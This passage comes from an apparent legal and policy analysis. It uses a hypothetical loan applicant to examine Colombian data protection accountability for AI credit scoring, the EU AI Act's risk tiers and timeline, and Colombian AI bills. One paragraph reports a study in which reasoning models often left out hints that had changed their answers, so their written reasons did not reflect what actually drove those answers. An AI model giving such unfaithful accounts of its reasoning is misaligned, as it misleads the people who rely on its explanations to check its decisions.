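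4. Correction: Marta sends a receipt showing that she had paid the bill before she applied. The phone company corrects its report, and the lender updates its copy and runs the model again. Her score rises to 585. The lender keeps her request, the dates and both results.
5. Human review: Marta's deposits are irregular because her customers pay her in cash and she banks it when she has time. A credit analyst looks at a full year of deposits, concludes that she can afford the installments and approves the loan. The lender records the analyst's name, evidence and reasons.

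The unpaid bill was an error in the data, and Marta's right to correction was enough to remove it. The deposits were recorded accurately, so the fault there was in the model's method, which treated them as a sign of risk. Human review solved this problem, but no Colombian rule clearly obliged the lender to offer it. Without that review, the lender would have refused Marta the loan even after her file was corrected.

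The third step also shows the weakness of the fintech circular. The lender could have met the circular's minimum by sending every rejected applicant the same list of common factors, such as debts, income and length of credit history. Marta would not have known which to dispute. Law 2157 requires "objective reasons" for the particular refusal, so a standard list would be a poor answer under that law.

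The lender needs the software firm's help to give a better explanation. Under article 34 of the RIPD's standards, the contract with an AI supplier acting as processor should require the supplier to provide enough information about how the system works, its limitations and the quality of its data. If the analyst keeps overruling the model for self-employed applicants, the lender should ask the firm to change it, because reviewing one file doesn't help applicants who never ask for a review.

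### Can a complex model give true reasons?

The lender could tell Marta how many points she had lost for each factor because the invented model adds and subtracts points. In many modern models, thousands of variables interact, and any short list of factors is an approximation. Brian Nougrères quotes a 2022 article by Ignacio Gavilán, who wrote that an explanation should accurately reflect the system's reasoning but also warned of "profound technical difficulties". Remolina's draft right of explainability includes almost the same requirement without the warning. In his 2023 essay, he had called the task achievable if there was the will, which is too optimistic.

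Language models can write convincing reasons that are not the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A lender that asks a chatbot why it rejected someone should therefore not treat the reply as evidence.

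The lender can test the system by removing the unpaid bill, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again. This shows how much the bill mattered in Marta's case, even if nobody can describe every calculation inside the model. The test does not give a complete explanation, but another person can check it.

A lender needs to know why its model rejected an applicant and be able to defend that reason. Suppose tests show that the model rejected her because of her neighborhood. That explanation is true, but the lender still has to show that her neighborhood is an acceptable ground for refusal. An employee may also cite low income, which is a good reason for refusal, when the model relied on her neighborhood.

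The European Commission's expert group on AI, which Brian Nougrères cites, says the need for explanation depends on the context and the consequences of a wrong result, and accepts that a more explainable system may be less accurate. Giving up explainability for accuracy is easy to accept for film recommendations but harder for loans, where a small gain in average accuracy may leave rejected applicants with no way to find an error.

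Colombian law does not ban opaque models, but article 26 puts the burden of proof on the controller, so a lender cannot answer the SIC by saying that its model is too complicated to examine. A lender that can neither test what drove a refusal nor have a qualified person justify it will struggle to prove that its measures are effective. Using a simpler model or letting a person decide would be safer.

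## Comparison with risk-based AI regulation

The Colombian duty to prove compliance applies to organizations because they process personal data. Under the EU AI Act, the best-known example of risk-based AI regulation, a company's duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and amended it in 2026. It has four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes:

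- Unacceptable risk: nine banned practices, such as social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High risk: uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.
- Limited risk: systems such as chatbots, which must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.
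- Minimal or no risk: everything else, which the Act leaves unregulated.

The bans are in article 5, and several have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim.

For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Deployers have fewer duties, but under article 27 some must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify the groups the system could affect, the specific harms it could cause, the human oversight they will provide, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

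Article 86 gives a person the right to have the deployer explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Much of this is not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

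| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; transparency rules for certain older systems that generate content |
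| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time.

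Articles 27 and 86 both depend on a system being high-risk, so they are unlikely to help a rejected loan applicant before December 2027.

### What Remolina takes from the Act

In the 2026 report, Remolina Angarita calls the Act a global reference point for AI regulation and stresses its preventive approach. He does not present the Colombian duty as an alternative to the Act. He covers only the parts of the Act that concern personal data and does not discuss whether Colombia should adopt its four levels of risk.

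Remolina's summary of article 27 is too broad because it says an assessment must come before high-risk systems are deployed, without saying which deployers must do one. In the 2024 text, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that buys software to sort job applications would not have to do an assessment.

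He also points out that this assessment complements the impact assessment already required by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has an accountability principle much like Colombia's, so EU companies must prove that they handle personal data lawfully whether or not they use AI. The EU added the AI Act because the European Commission considered existing legislation "insufficient" for the specific problems of AI. Colombia has an equivalent of the GDPR but not of the AI Act.

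Remolina Angarita proposed adding a modified version of the EU's bans to the RIPD's standards, but the network did not do so. The EU bans certain uses of AI systems, whereas his draft would have banned certain kinds of personal data processing. The draft could therefore have covered a social score that a city calculated with an ordinary spreadsheet, which the AI Act would probably not cover, but it would have missed a manipulative AI system that used no personal data.

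### The two models compared

| | Colombian accountability | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Processing personal data | A regulated use of AI, or supplying a general-purpose model |
| When proof is due | When the SIC asks; an impact study before design if the risk is high | Before a high-risk system goes on sale, and throughout its life |
| Who holds the duty | The controller; processors have narrower duties | Mainly the provider; deployers have fewer duties |
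| Who checks | The SIC | Often the provider itself before sale, sometimes an outside body; public authorities afterward |
| Uses banned outright | No list of AI uses | Nine practices |
| Maximum fine | 2,000 monthly minimum wages | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, for banned practices |
| In force | Since 2013 | In stages, from 2025 to 2028 |

Both models require more where the risk is greater, and both can require an impact assessment before a risky project starts. They differ in who decides what is risky. EU lawmakers put credit scoring on the high-risk list, so a lender there will have little room to dispute that classification. In Colombia, Marta's lender decides whether its scoring model poses a high risk, and the SIC may not examine that decision until years later, if at all.

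For low-risk systems, the Colombian duty is wider than the AI Act's. The online shop that recommends saucepans would have almost nothing to prove under the AI Act, but Colombian law still requires it to be able to show where it got its customers' data and what they agreed to.

The bans make the most difference where people might consent. Suppose a call center wants software to read its employees' emotions from their faces. In the EU, the employer may not use it, even if every employee agrees. Law 1581 treats biometric data as sensitive but allows a controller to process them with the person's explicit authorization. The decree also forbids making an activity conditional on providing sensitive data, so an employee could refuse. But an employee who needs the job might not feel free to refuse, so the EU's ban gives better protection in this case.

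The EU and Colombia also set fines differently. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, whereas Colombia's is the same for companies of any size. Under Law 1581, the SIC cannot fine public bodies and must refer their cases to the Procuraduría, the office that disciplines public officials. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems.

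### What data protection law misses

Some AI systems can hurt people without processing any personal data. For example, a program that balances the load on a power grid can black out a hospital, and the EU lists safety components of critical infrastructure among its high-risk uses. Article 26 does not apply to such a program, so the usual defenses of the Colombian duty, that it is already in force and covers every sector, do not address this risk. Other Colombian laws may make the operator liable for the damage, but they would not necessarily require the operator to test the program before using it.

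Political fakes are a less obvious case. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* describes a Facebook page that published 1,146 AI-generated videos from September 2025 and drew 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned Abelardo de la Espriella, now Colombia's president, and all fifty favored his government and featured invented reporters and witnesses. The journalist who investigated the page did not find out who ran it or link it to the government or the campaign. The invented witnesses have no personal data to protect, and although de la Espriella does, the videos flattered him. Law 1581 gives the misled viewers no claim unless the page also misused their data. Transparency rules like the EU's might not have helped much either, because Facebook had labeled the videos as AI content and some viewers still believed them.

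Data protection law also deals poorly with harm to groups. If a credit model rejects women slightly more often than men with the same finances, no woman can see the pattern in her own file. The SIC could ask the lender for rejection rates by sex under article 26, but no Colombian data protection rule sets a limit on the acceptable gap. Article 27 of the AI Act at least requires some deployers to identify the groups at risk.

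Data protection law can restrict testing for bias. A lender can check directly whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group only if it knows its applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data under Law 1581. The EU's AI Act includes an exception for this kind of testing. Colombian lenders would usually need applicants' explicit authorization, and those who gave it might not be representative of all applicants.

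Foreign developers' Colombian customers are still accountable to the SIC, which makes it less of a problem that the developers are abroad. But this accountability does not give the SIC access to tests held in California. The AI Act applies to providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based. Remolina Angarita proposed adding a chapter on the international collection of personal data to the RIPD's standards, which suggests that he considered the existing text inadequate on this point.

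He is more worried about the SIC's capacity. He cites a 2024 European Commission report in which data protection authorities said that their enforcement was limited mainly by a lack of resources and of technical and legal knowledge. He writes that authorities cannot protect everyone's rights, because they are short of money and staff and the number of complaints keeps rising.

His answer for Colombia is SIC Facilita, an online service in which the SIC helps people and companies settle disputes. It began handling data protection cases in February 2019, while he was in office. By March 2022 it had resolved 76.7% of 9,635 requests, in 20 days on average, compared with about six months for a formal case. These figures come from the SIC's account of his own term. The service is useful, though in about 83% of the claims up to March 2023, people wanted a negative credit report removed. It could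 have dealt with Marta's unpaid phone bill, but it is not designed to find out whether a scoring model treats thousands of self-employed people unfairly.

Putting the burden of proof on companies saves the SIC some work, but its staff must still be able to tell a good test from a bad one. A separate AI authority would need the same expertise. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act were partly a response to difficulties in setting up national governance.

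The best argument for the data protection route is that it needs no list of risky uses. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. They added the ninth ban two years after adopting the Act. Colombia's Law 1581 of 2012 covers chatbots without Congress having had to foresee them.

### Colombian bills in late 2026

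Colombia still has no general law on AI. The previous government's Bill 043 of 2025 lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote, according to Revista Raya. The science ministry had combined more than thirteen initiatives into the bill, and President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress to treat it as urgent. Another general bill, inspired by the EU Act, had lapsed about a year earlier.

Bill 043 also sorted AI by risk. It would have banned covert manipulation and social scoring, and allowed live facial recognition in public only in urgent cases and with a judge's permission. It would have classed systems for hiring, state subsidies and criminal investigations as high-risk. The bill would have created an authority led by the science ministry. An employer using AI to choose staff could therefore have had to answer to that authority about the system and to the SIC about the data.

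Lozano (2026) reports in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* that the technology industry's trade association asked Congress to shelve the bill. The association argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. The second figure is a weak argument, because a law on high-risk AI would cost little to companies that don't use AI.

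In March 2026, 28 bills in Congress dealt with AI in some way, according to *Intervención ciudadana colectiva de la Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor* (2026). The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia, a forum that two Bogotá universities run, wrote the document as comments on Bill 043. The forum also raised the need for a statutory law, like Law 1581. Congress uses statutory laws to regulate fundamental rights, and they require an absolute majority and prior review by the Constitutional Court.

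New general bills soon followed. Revista Raya counted at least three in September, although its journalist mentioned only two in his October article. In Semana magazine's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), one lawyer said that one of the new bills, Bill 025 of 2026, largely repeats Bill 043. Another expected the new government not to support Bill 025 as it stands, because such rules could hurt the industry.

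Efforts to reform data protection law have made little more progress. Remolina Angarita describes a 108-article bill from August 2023 that would have replaced Law 1581 and covered foreign companies offering goods or services in Colombia. Its sponsors withdrew it in May 2024. In August 2025 Congress received a statutory bill to bring Colombian law closer to the GDPR. A year later, lawyers interviewed for Semana's *La privacidad entra en la era de la IA con una regulación* (2026) doubted that reform would be a priority, and one noted that the president's program had no proposal on data protection. The Constitution also requires Congress to pass a statutory law within a single legislative year, and the legislative year in which Congress received this bill ended in June 2026.

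A 2024 bill came closest to Remolina's argument. It would have adapted existing data protection rules to AI rather than starting from levels of risk, but it did not become law. An opponent of his view could object that no bill is needed if the rules already apply to AI. The best answer is that, although they do, they fit it badly in places, such as consent for training data, and that Congress could settle points on which companies now dispute the SIC's powers.

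There is no evidence of Remolina's position on that bill or on the bills that sort AI by risk. In the 2026 report, he surveys Colombian bills on data protection and the state's data infrastructure without clearly endorsing them. His university was active in the debate through the forum, but Juan David Gutiérrez was its coordinator there. The Org lists Remolina as director of a master's program, but Gutiérrez signed as the program's director in March 2026, so the listing is probably out of date.

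The government's priorities in Congress in November included a fiscal adjustment law and an anti-terrorism statute, according to El Espectador's *El Congreso entra en su recta final* (2026). The government is also preparing to use more AI. El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) reported on 27 November that the state procurement agency had drafted a guide to using AI in public contracting. If an agency used AI to compare bids from individual contractors, Law 1581 would apply to their data, but the SIC could not fine the agency for violating the law.
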